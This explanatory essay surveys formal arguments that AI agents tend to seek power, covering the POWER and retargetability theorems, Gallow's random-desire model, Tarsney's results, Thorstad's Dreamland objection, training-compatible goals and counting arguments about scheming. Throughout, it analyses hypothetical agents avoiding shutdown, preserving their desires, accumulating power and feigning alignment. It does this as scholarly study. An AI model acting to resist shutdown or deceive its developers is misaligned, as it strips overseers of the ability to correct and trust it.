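An action that seeks more POWER can be optimal less often than one that seeks less. The results are therefore not true by definition, even though POWER is an average of optimal values and the theorems concern optimal behaviour.

The published paper proves this with a small environment in which the agent can go north or north-east. After going north, the agent can still reach three long-run outcomes, but after going north-east it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ equal to 1, POWER is 3/4 after going north and 2/3 after going north-east. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those that rank highest the outcome reachable only by going north. For all the others, going north is a longer route to the best outcome. The copying theorem for optimal actions doesn't apply here because the two actions lead to some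 of the same states.

The early version has a different counterexample, which depends on the shape of the reward distribution. The agent can go up to a state where it must stay, or go right along a path of two states that ends in a choice between two final states. Going right gives the agent more power by any sensible definition, since only that route leaves a choice. The rewards follow a quadratic distribution, in which the chance of a reward below x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. With γ at 0.12, Turner and colleagues report that going up is optimal for about 91% of reward functions.

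The direction of this result is correct, but the 91% figure is not. Going up is optimal if its reward exceeds a weighted average of the rewards on the other route. At this discount rate, the weights are 0.88 for the first state on the path, about 0.106 for the second and about 0.014 for the better of the two final states. The probability that a single reward exceeds this average is 1 minus the mean of the average's square, or about 51%. At any discount rate, the weighted average has a mean of at least 2/3, so the mean of its square is at least 4/9 and the probability can't exceed 5/9, or about 56%.

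A slim majority still favours the option with fewer choices, because most draws from this distribution are high and a few are very low. A low reward pulls down any mixture that includes it, so a single reward beats the mixture slightly more than half the time. With uniform rewards, the effect disappears and going right has the advantage for every γ above 0. The example still shows that counting choices isn't enough to tell which action more goals favour, but the north-east case is much better evidence that the exceptions can be large.

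POWER can also credit an agent with abilities it doesn't have in practice. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, so your POWER is high whenever you enter a shop that sells it. Turner and colleagues suggest an alternative measure based on the best policy the agent knows about. By that measure, an agent gains power by learning, and a few options it can find may be worth more than many it can't. Their main theorems nonetheless assume an agent that always acts optimally in a finite environment it can observe completely. They state that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

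### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the permutation argument does not need the assumption of optimality, which looks like the easiest of these assumptions to attack because no trained system is optimal in any complicated environment. The argument relies instead on the fact that changing an agent's goal can change what it does.

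"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" covers any decision procedure that takes a *parameter*, such as a utility function, and returns a probability for each outcome. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A. The permuted settings must also belong to the family under consideration, which is easy to ensure if every utility function is allowed but may be hard if only realistic ones are.

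Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with Pac-Man, the video game character who runs through a maze pursued by ghosts. In their simplified version, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and for each decision procedure we can count how many make survival more likely than death:

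| How the agent picks an outcome | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random, with better outcomes more likely | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random from those worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random, ignoring utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The agent that picks the lowest utility survives as often as the one that picks the highest, so the effect comes from there being two ways to survive and one way to die, rather than from pursuing goals well. The only exception is the agent that always chooses death, because changing its utilities doesn't change its choice.

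The fourth row describes a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any outcome above some threshold. The theorem's coverage of satisficers matters because people often propose satisficing as a way to make AI systems less extreme. In this example, two outcomes always pass the threshold. If death is one of them, the agent picks it half the time. Otherwise, the agent survives for certain. Averaged over the six orders, it survives two thirds of the time, the same as the maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, as long as the larger set contains the required copies of the smaller.

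The satisficer in the theorem picks at random from all the outcomes that are good enough, regardless of how much effort they take to bring about. A milk robot like this might pick a final state in which there is milk in the kitchen and the robot owns a large dairy business, because so many acceptable states are elaborate. A robot that stopped at the first workable plan it found, or chose the one that took the least effort, would go to the shop. Its choice would depend on something besides the utility of the outcome, so the theorem doesn't cover that robot. The result is a good reason not to rely on a threshold alone for safety, but it is not a reason to think that every agent with modest standards will seek power.

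Choosing an outcome at random is different from choosing actions at random. Pac-Man survives for a while if he picks a random final outcome and steers towards it, because most outcomes come late in the game. If he moves at random, a ghost soon catches him. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

### Montezuma's Revenge

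To cover trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli treat the training process as the decision procedure. This procedure takes a reward function as its parameter and outputs a probability distribution over the policies that training might produce. Their main case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. They analyze what different algorithms could learn in it, proving some parts and arguing informally for others, but they don't run a new training experiment.

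Turner and Tadepalli begin with the first move, when the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, then for every reward function in an orbit that leads it to go down, at least four lead it to choose another action. They show that the same ratio holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries out actions and then settles on the one that seems best.

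Now suppose that the player will die unless it goes down the ladder first. If we permute the rewards of actions, most reward functions lead to death, because four of the five actions are fatal. If we permute the rewards of later outcomes instead, most lead to survival, because nearly all of those outcomes require being alive. Both calculations are correct. The prediction depends on whether the agent's goals concern what it does now or what happens later, and the theorem can't be used to determine which kind of goals a real system will have. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

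For longer-term goals, they consider rewards that depend on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. An agent that leaves the first room can reach far more screens than one that stays, because it can visit other rooms and collect more combinations of items. A planner that could find and reach the screen with the highest reward would therefore leave the room under the great majority of permutations of those rewards.

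Real algorithms can't search every possible future. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards considered. Changing the reward can't redirect it to something it never finds, so it isn't retargetable in the relevant sense. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms, and a reward that sums fixed values for the items the player holds at the end. The player can get a key by staying in the first room, and can also get a sword by leaving. If training produced an agent that stayed for the key, the key must have been worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values would produce an agent that left to get the sword.

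This is more realistic than permuting the rewards of every possible screen, because it changes only the values of four kinds of item, and a designer might choose any of those values. But the argument assumes that the values are all positive and all different. If they are, the swap is unnecessary for a perfect optimiser, since a key and a sword together are always worth more than a key. If all the values were negative, the best final inventory would be empty, and no reshuffling of the values would give the agent a reason to leave. So even for this small family, the answer still depends on the range of rewards a designer would consider.

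Turner and Tadepalli speculate, based on the contrast between DQN and better explorers, that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. A method that can train an agent to clean rooms, write programs or run a warehouse is useful because changing the reward changes what the agent brings about. If most of the outcomes the agent can be trained to bring about require power, they expect most reward settings to produce agents that seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much we can learn about existential risk from such results.

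Applying the result from the game to the real world requires at least two further assumptions. The first is that training on different rewards would give the agent correspondingly different goals. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to rewiring the reward circuits in a person's brain, and they label it as speculation. The second is that the set of rewards developers might plausibly use contains enough permutations of its own members for the counting to work. Exploration makes it possible to redirect an agent towards outcomes that need power, but we can't infer from this how often developers would choose rewards that do so.

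## What holds when little is assumed about goals

Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent that maximises expected utility, and asks what an observer could predict about it without knowing anything about its goals or guessing which rewards developers will choose.

### Desires drawn at random

In Gallow's model, a *world* is a complete way that history might go, and Sia's desires give every world a number. Gallow calls the desires randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

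- The observer's best guess about how much Sia values a world is the same for every world.
- Values above that guess are as likely as values equally far below it.
- Learning how much Sia values some worlds reveals nothing about how much it values others.

Gallow proves that, under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer any one act to another as the reverse. The gap between the two expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each distributed symmetrically around the same average, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. Without that symmetry, the result can fail. Under the quadratic distribution from Turner's early counterexample, for instance, high values are more common than low ones, and Sia would prefer a sure outcome to a coin toss between two others about 53% of the time.

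A world also includes what Sia did to get there. Going to the shop and coming home with nothing is a different world from spending the evening at home with an empty fridge, and Sia might like one and hate the other. Gallow defends this choice with the example of an agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi. The agent might prefer not to stop calculating in order to disempower humanity, and an estimate of how likely it is to do so shouldn't rule out that preference by assumption.

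### Three weak biases

An act must beat every alternative to be Sia's best option, so no single act can be best more than half the time. But some acts are more likely to be best than others. Gallow says Sia is biased toward an act if the probability that she would choose it from n options is greater than 1/n.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow derives it by also assuming that the values of the possible worlds all come from the same normal distribution. An act that is certain to lead to one world is worth exactly what that world is worth, which may be a lot or very little, while an act that could lead to many worlds is worth their average. Because averages of independent values tend to stay near the middle, the more predictable act is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

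Gallow measures an act's predictability by squaring the probability of each world it might lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for the milk robot's trip to the supermarket and about 0.76 for its 70:30 gamble on the corner shop. If the robot had random desires like Sia's, it would take the gamble about 31% of the time, go to the supermarket about 34.5% of the time and stay at home about 34.5% of the time. The shares in Gallow's own illustration are 38%, 33% and 29%. With three options, no share can fall below 25%.

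Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can pick whichever it prefers. If it changes them, the only possible outcome is *a* with altered desires. When the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three, the same ratio as in Turner's candy example. Gallow thinks the same mechanism applies to many other decisions, and calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But there are exceptions. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but each press makes it want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one restores the original desire. Sia then has no reason to protect its present desire, because the act it wants to perform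 is the one that changes it.

The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. In a game with ten prizes of independent and identically distributed value, Sia can either take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Waiting on the first day is best nine times in ten, because nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting. This is compatible with the limit of one half, which applies to complete plans. "Take the first prize" and "wait for the fourth" are equally likely to be the better plan. Gallow shows that the bias appears whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides each day, taking into account what it will want to do later.

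### Why Gallow thinks this falls short

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what it will choose once it is cleverer. Favouring options that lead to more choices also isn't the same as favouring survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. All but one of its possible plans start with pulling the trigger, so Sia will probably play.

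The biases are also too weak to support Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to exterminate humanity.

It isn't even clear which way the biases point. A future without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict. People might threaten Sia's later choices or give it more decisions to make, and they might want to change its desires or could help satisfy them. Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Thorstad reads Gallow as casting doubt on the claim that the argument for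 power-seeking needs few assumptions about agents, and adds that the argument may also need assumptions about how agents learn and where they are trained.

In a 2023 forum discussion of Gallow's draft, one commenter imagined an agent that spends a million steps making small edits to a list of 1,000 numbers describing the world. The agent could use early steps to gain technology that makes its later edits larger, and the commenter thought most random goals would favour this. Gallow replied that the example involves two opposing biases. More plans may begin with a step towards power, but those plans may also be less predictable, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

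The commenter answered that comparing plans in pairs misses what convergence means, because nearly all of the best plans might begin by improving technology even if any two plans are equally likely to be the better one. To remove both of Gallow's effects, the commenter then made the environment predictable and kept the number of available actions the same, so that the upgrade only made each later edit ten times larger. Under Gallow's own conditions, the upgrade would have no advantage, since it leads to as many possible histories as any other first step. It gains an advantage only if the value of a history depends on where the numbers end up, and reaching distant values is more useful than reaching nearby ones.

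### When similar worlds have similar value

Other commenters in the same discussion objected to the condition that the value Sia assigns to each world is independent of the value it assigns to any other. If Sia loves getting milk on a wet Tuesday, we would expect it to like getting milk on a dry one, but Gallow's model treats the two preferences as unrelated.

Gallow defended the weighting as the most natural one available. One commenter suggested instead using a Gaussian process, a way of drawing random functions that can give similar inputs similar values. The commenter who described the million-step agent had also proposed drawing its utility function this way.

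Replacing independence with similarity doesn't consistently help either side. If all the values still follow a joint normal distribution with the same average, any two acts remain equally likely to be the better one. Other results change a lot:

- If the last nine of the ten prizes are nearly identical, waiting keeps open little more than one alternative to the first prize. The share of goals that favour waiting falls from 90% to about half.
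- If Sia cares only about whether it ends up alive, the advantage of Russian roulette also falls to an even split. Agents that want to live take the safe option and agents that want to die keep playing.
- In the million-step example, similarity makes the upgrade useful. Small edits can reach only worlds much like the present one, which Sia values about equally, whereas larger edits can reach worlds that it might value far more.

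The objection is therefore serious, and it undermines some of Gallow's evidence against convergence as well as some of the evidence for it. It also reduces how much an observer can predict without knowing the agent's goals, because someone has to decide which worlds the agent would regard as similar, and an agent that collects photographs of wet streets, for example, would not regard the two Tuesdays as alike.

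### No complete ranking of power

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow, because an even-handed weighting in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to make values independent or balance them around an average. Under any such weighting, random agents tend to choose a larger set of lotteries over a smaller set it contains, but in most real choices neither option contains the other. Tarsney therefore asks whether some measure could rank every pair of situations by power and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

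Tarsney's Proposition 5 says that no such ranking exists. The proof needs only one pair of situations. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two powers:

- It can *rule out* one outcome, in which case each of the other nine has a probability of 1/9.
- It can *promote* one outcome, which then has a probability of 3/12, while each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

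An agent that is easy to please might value nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. It prefers the power to rule out an outcome, because ruling out the bad one gives it an expected utility of 1. If it promotes one of the good outcomes instead, the bad one still happens one time in twelve, so its expected utility is 11/12, or about 0.917.

A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it an expected value of 1/9, or about 0.111, while promoting the good one gives it 3/12, or 0.25, so it prefers the power to promote outcomes over the power to rule them out.

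We can get either kind of agent from a weighting that treats all ten outcomes alike by choosing the exceptional outcome at random. Such a weighting excludes most possible goals, which Tarsney's conditions forbid, but we can fix this by spreading a tiny amount of probability over the excluded goals. Nearly all agents drawn from one weighting will then want the power to rule out an outcome, while nearly all drawn from the other will want the power to promote one. A ranking that puts either power first is therefore wrong under one of the weightings. Ranking them equal is wrong under both, because it implies that neither power is the likelier choice.

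One natural measure of power takes the highest probability that the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes, then averages over all the sets. The average is about 0.583 for the power to promote outcomes and about 0.555 for the power to rule them out. But in a population of easy-to-please agents, almost all would choose the power to rule outcomes out.

An observer who picks a particular weighting can still make a prediction. In this example, ruling out is better whenever the eight outcomes between the agent's best and worst have an average utility more than five eighths of the way from the worst to the best. If the ten utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, this happens about 11% of the time, so about 89% of agents would promote. But that figure depends on the uniform distribution, and Tarsney argues that ignorance alone doesn't justify choosing it.

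The two agents disagree because they want power for different purposes. An agent that would be happy with almost any future mainly wants protection from a few disasters, whereas an agent with a single ambition wants the means to achieve it. Without knowing which kind of goal is more common, an observer can't say which of the two situations gives more power in any sense that predicts behaviour.

### The exception for absolute power

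*Absolute power*, as Tarsney defines it, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes the power to rule out outcomes and the power to promote them, so the two agents no longer disagree about which situation is better. No situation is better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly as control improves, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive.

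How much an agent would give up for absolute power still depends on its goals and its present position. The easy-to-please agent that can rule out its one bad outcome already has an expected utility of 1, so absolute power would add nothing. The hard-to-please agent with the power to promote has an expected utility of only 0.25, which absolute power would raise to 1. It would accept nearly a 75% risk of an outcome it values at 0 for the remaining chance of absolute power. If its chance of success were only 1%, the attempt would be worth 0.01, and the agent would do better to keep the modest power it has.

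Because of this exception, the conclusion depends on how much power an agent can realistically obtain. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless they already expect very good outcomes without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If future AI systems instead live in a world like the present human one, even the strongest of them can't hope for such control. Seeking power would be very risky and would rule out other things they might want, such as a quiet private life, so we might learn relatively little about their behaviour from instrumental convergence.

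This makes the thesis hard to test on weak systems. An agent with no prospect of gaining control may behave modestly because trying isn't worthwhile, but the same goal could lead it to choose differently if it became much more capable.

### Goals about whole histories

Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes, and the Markov models of Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states. An agent might also care about how events unfold or about its own actions, which can strengthen or remove the case for seeking power.

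Take a robot that can switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it sets a lamp to light or dark at each of three later steps. If it switches itself off, the lamp stays dark. Suppose that the values of all the possibilities are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, and that the robot can tell whether it is running:

| What the goal is about | Possibilities if it stays on | Possibilities if it switches off | Goals that favour staying on |
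|---|---|---|---|
| How things stand at the end | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Everything that happens to the lamp | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Every command the robot issues | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the switched-off robot still formally issues commands, though they have no effect, like the log of actions in the earlier discussion of shutdown. If the robot cares about the lamp's whole history, it has more reason to stay on, because a running robot can produce many more histories than a switched-off one. That advantage disappears if the robot cares about the commands themselves, since both first moves lead to the same number of command sequences.

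Any behaviour is optimal for some goal of this kind, because we can assign 1 to the exact history an agent produces and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact to argue that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between maximising expected utility and having goals. Consistency rules out no behaviour, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, so an observer who knows only that an agent maximises *some* utility function can't predict that it will seek power.

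Tarsney suggests a partial defence. If we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to have a built-in dislike of power-seeking than a built-in liking for it, so agents with preferences about their own actions might still choose power more often than not. This argument is plausible for agents that also care about outcomes, because the likes and dislikes roughly cancel out across agents and power is still useful. The argument fails for the robot in the last row of the table, which cares only about its commands.

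Another reply is that real goals have to be fairly simple. An agent that makes 1,000 two-way choices can produce about 10³⁰¹ sequences of actions. A typical random utility function gives each sequence its own unrelated value, and no physical machine could store that many numbers. A goal that fits inside a machine must therefore ignore nearly all the differences between sequences. The goal "as much milk as possible", for example, depends on one feature of the world and treats countless sequences as equally good. If most of the weight goes to such goals, extra control is useful again, because many different sequences can serve the same end.

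The reply works against utility functions that are little more than enormous lookup tables, but some goals that don't favour power are also very simple. "Always issue the first command" takes fewer words to state than most goals about milk, and it would be easy to make a robot twitch at random by connecting its motors to a random-number generator. Favouring simple goals restores convergence only if most of them, suitably weighted, concern later outcomes that more control would help bring about. Not knowing which goals an AI system will have gives us no reason to believe this. One commenter in the discussion of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary weighting comes from how developers actually train AI systems.

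## From possible goals to trained goals

If the weighting that matters is the one training produces, then a theorem about most possible goals predicts nothing about a real system until someone connects the two. The connecting argument often goes unstated. Written out, it has three premises:

1. *Majority*: whatever goal we start from, most reshufflings of it favour keeping options open, which includes staying switched on.
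2. *Random draw*: training picks a system's goal roughly as a lottery would, so the most numerous kinds of goal are also the most likely.
3. *Pursuit*: the system pursues its goal competently, in a world that resembles the model.

Together, Majority and Random draw imply that a trained system will probably keep its options open and avoid being switched off. The theorems support Majority within their models, but they don't model training, so Random draw needs separate support. A forum post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), describes the general reasoning behind Random draw. It says that if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Most of the dispute is about whether training gives us a strong reason to expect goals that don't lead to this behavior.

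The conclusion can hold even if goals aren't drawn entirely at random. In the textbook grid world, a patient agent avoids shutdown under 10 out of 11 reward functions. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown three times as likely as each goal that doesn't. The agent still avoids shutdown with probability 10/13, or about 77%. A tenfold bias makes the odds even, and a hundredfold bias lowers the probability to about 9%. The conclusion therefore survives only a mild bias, and developers train systems in order to bias them strongly. Thorstad calls the theorems "designer-neutral" and thinks they show at most that designers should use some judgement.

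### Values that could easily have been different

Thorstad also objects that reshuffling is "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. A theorem about reshufflings can therefore bear on behaviour only through a claim about nearby agents, meaning agents the same developers might easily have produced instead. An agent that values being switched off at 3 and nothing else above 2 will switch itself off, although most reshufflings of its values would have it do something else. Those reshufflings are worrying if the agent got its values by luck, so that slightly different training would have scrambled them.

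Thorstad's human example is meant to show that we can't assume this. Thorstad values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with the two numbers swapped would rob her. But it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have had the swapped values with different parents and a different upbringing, even if a few people do have them.

Adding more crimes doesn't change this. Suppose Thorstad could also blackmail the lady, valued at −150, or murder her, valued at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. With 99 possible crimes, 99% of the assignments would, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make anyone more likely to commit one.

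One possible reply is that people share evolved dispositions and long childhoods, which an AI system lacks. Thorstad thinks a system needs much less, and that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning could still reliably conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. He moves quickly here from the claim that a system would learn what people value to the claim that it would share those values. In the earlier version of the paper, he grants that a system might have moral understanding without moral motivation, but holds that anyone who expects this must argue for it.

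Thorstad's own evidence mostly concerns whether a model understands its instructions. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a system trained on human text won't misread such an instruction as crudely as older thought experiments suggest. It is much weaker evidence about what the same system would do during a long task, when nobody is asking it about ethics.

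A better reply is that the example involves values that are hard to dislodge, because most people have had many direct and indirect lessons about not robbing old ladies. A person's preference between two fruits they have never tasted could much more easily have gone the other way. Training might similarly fix a system's values firmly in familiar situations and leave them nearly arbitrary in unfamiliar ones. The example rules out reshuffling as a general account of how agents come by their values, but not as an account of their values in unfamiliar situations.

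Thorstad thinks that even if we granted Random draw in full, the theorems would support the wrong claim. They most directly concern avoiding shutdown. In the usual argument for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance explains why people couldn't switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them. It doesn't explain why the system would try, since an agent might avoid shutdown in order to save whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they extrapolated this from their results and didn't prove it.

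### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland example keeps the agent's values fixed and changes its environment. In the original problem, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with a few states to move between, or it can shut down, which is a single state it can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can't get out. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

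If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that predicted agents would tend to avoid shutdown then implies that they will tend to enter Dreamland, at every discount rate. Adding dream states can make this tendency as strong as we like. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in the 11-state grid world with 90 dream states, again with independent rewards. A patient agent now enters Dreamland under 90 out of 100 reward functions, whereas it accepted shutdown under only 1 in 11.

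If defenders of the theorems accept this prediction, they have found an easy safety measure, since developers could build a Dreamland and tell their agents about it. The threat would then not be what Thorstad calls "durable". Defenders who reject the prediction will probably say that a sophisticated agent would notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and would value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer. But if 90 dream states deserve no more weight than one, counting states doesn't predict behaviour, which removes the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

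If Dreamland stays open, the agent can wait outside and keep every option available. The theorem then no longer applies, because it requires that each region be reachable only through its own entrance. Even so, a patient agent will eventually enter Dreamland if its best state is there, which is the case for 90% of goals in the example.

Another reply is that the real world is bigger than any Dreamland. An agent outside could build its own sheep-counting computer, so the outside contains a copy of Dreamland and much more. This seems correct as a point about counting, but it preserves the prediction only by counting microscopic differences between states, which no developer would reward and few systems would ever represent. The log of past actions that removed the advantage of avoiding shutdown in the earlier example depended on the same kind of differences.

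The most convincing reply is that a trained robot would ignore Dreamland because nothing there gets milk into a kitchen. Developers reward effects on the outside world, so systems probably come to care about it. If that is right, Dreamland isn't an easy fix after all. But this reply relies on a claim about what training produces, and counting states does not support that claim.

Some work outside philosophy also models shutdown as many states. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) represents it as a set of "safe states" that an agent can't leave once it has entered. The paper starts from an agent that does not resist shutdown and investigates how fragile that behaviour is. This is much closer to Thorstad's question about nearby agents than counting all possible reshufflings is.

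### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to account for training in the theorems. They accept that training shapes goals, and they reshuffle only the parts of those goals that training left undetermined.

They divide the possible states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. They represent a goal as a reward function and call it *training-compatible* if it makes the trained agent's action the best one in every state visited during training. If every delivery in the milk robot's training ended with a customer pressing "confirm", then getting milk into the house and getting the button pressed are both training-compatible goals.

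Experimenters trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in a new state, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to further new states. The agent collects the shutdown reward once. Some of the other states are *recurrent*, which means that the agent can keep coming back to them, or stay there, and collect the reward repeatedly. Let V be the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted. If shutdown is the best choice, then

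r(off) ≥ V × r(s)

where r(off) is the shutdown reward and r(s) is the reward of the recurrent state. If the agent is patient enough for V to be greater than 1, the shutdown reward must be the larger of the two. Now swap them. Returning to the recurrent state brings in V × r(off), which is more than r(off) and therefore more than the reward now attached to shutdown. The swapped goal favours staying on. It also fits the training record as well as the original did, because neither state appeared in training.

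If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown is matched with n different goals that don't. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

How many states qualify depends on the discount rate, γ. For a state that the agent reaches after t steps and then never leaves, V is γ^(t − 1)/(1 − γ). Only states one step away qualify when γ is 0.5, but states up to 22 steps away qualify when it is 0.9, and states up to 459 steps away when it is 0.99. An agent with a low γ in a sparse environment might have very few qualifying states.

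Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal at all, that goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, γ is high, and no training state is reachable from the new one. Their result depends on several of these assumptions more than it appears to.

Banning negative rewards assumes that continuing is never worse than nothing. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we subtract 1 from each. The ranking of states stays the same, but each further step now lowers the agent's total reward, while shutdown lowers it only once. A sufficiently patient agent will therefore nearly always choose shutdown. Turner's models don't have this problem, because the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever.

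The proof also requires that swapping rewards in unseen states leaves the training behaviour optimal. This holds if the agent could not reach the new states from the training states. But suppose the milk robot passed an unlocked warehouse every day in training and never went in. If its goal had made some state inside the warehouse hugely rewarding, it would have gone in, so that goal is inconsistent with its training behaviour. Repeatedly declining chances to gain power is some evidence about an agent's goals, and the theorem doesn't account for it.

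Shutdown must also be new to the agent. If a manufacturer switches its robots off every night during training, their training has included shutdown, or at least something very like it. But in the model, an unseen state can have any reward, however closely it resembles a familiar one.

This is the Random draw assumption again, applied only to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume a uniform draw, although their proof needs only that swapping the rewards of unseen states makes a goal neither more nor less likely. CoinRun is evidence against even this weaker assumption. If rewards in unseen levels were arbitrary, the agent should have gone almost anywhere when the coin moved, since its behavior in training was compatible with wanting to stand next to any particular wall. Instead it ran to the end of the level, so it had carried over something quite specific from training, though not what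 the developers wanted.

Krakovna and Kramar showed that a goal can fit the training record and still lead a system to avoid shutdown, and that there may be far more compatible goals that lead it to avoid shutdown than to accept it. How often training produces each kind of goal depends on how neural networks generalise. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, the result still relies on an idealization, but one about training-compatibility rather than optimality.

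### Networks that should have failed

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that such counts are worthless because of how networks generalise. Their essay is about *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith had given a counting argument for expecting scheming. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would behave well for strategic reasons. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward, and training should tend to produce one.

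Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network that has learned a task must answer unseen questions correctly, but one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers to them. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, so training should produce one of those.

They work this out for a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network was trained on 992 problems. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions answer all 992 correctly, and the share of these that get even half of the remaining problems right was too small for their software to compute. Yet the trained network could solve problems it had not been trained on. Compared with a random draw from the functions that fit the training data, training is heavily biased toward those that generalize, and this bias is far larger than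 the hundredfold one that reversed the grid-world result.

Neural networks can generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. In one comparison, these networks had nearly perfect scores on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, though the parameters it found were close to those of the bad networks. Larger networks can represent more bad functions, but they usually generalise better than small ones.

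Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, under which we give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the options are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. Dreamland has the same problem, since shutdown counts as one state and dreaming as 90, though the two may be much the same outcome.

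Some philosophers keep a restricted version of the principle, which applies only to whatever explains everything else. That would help the counting argument if goals explained behaviour. Belrose and Pope think instead that a network learns many habits of response, and that "goal" is our label for the pattern. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given more plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the classifier, like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital.

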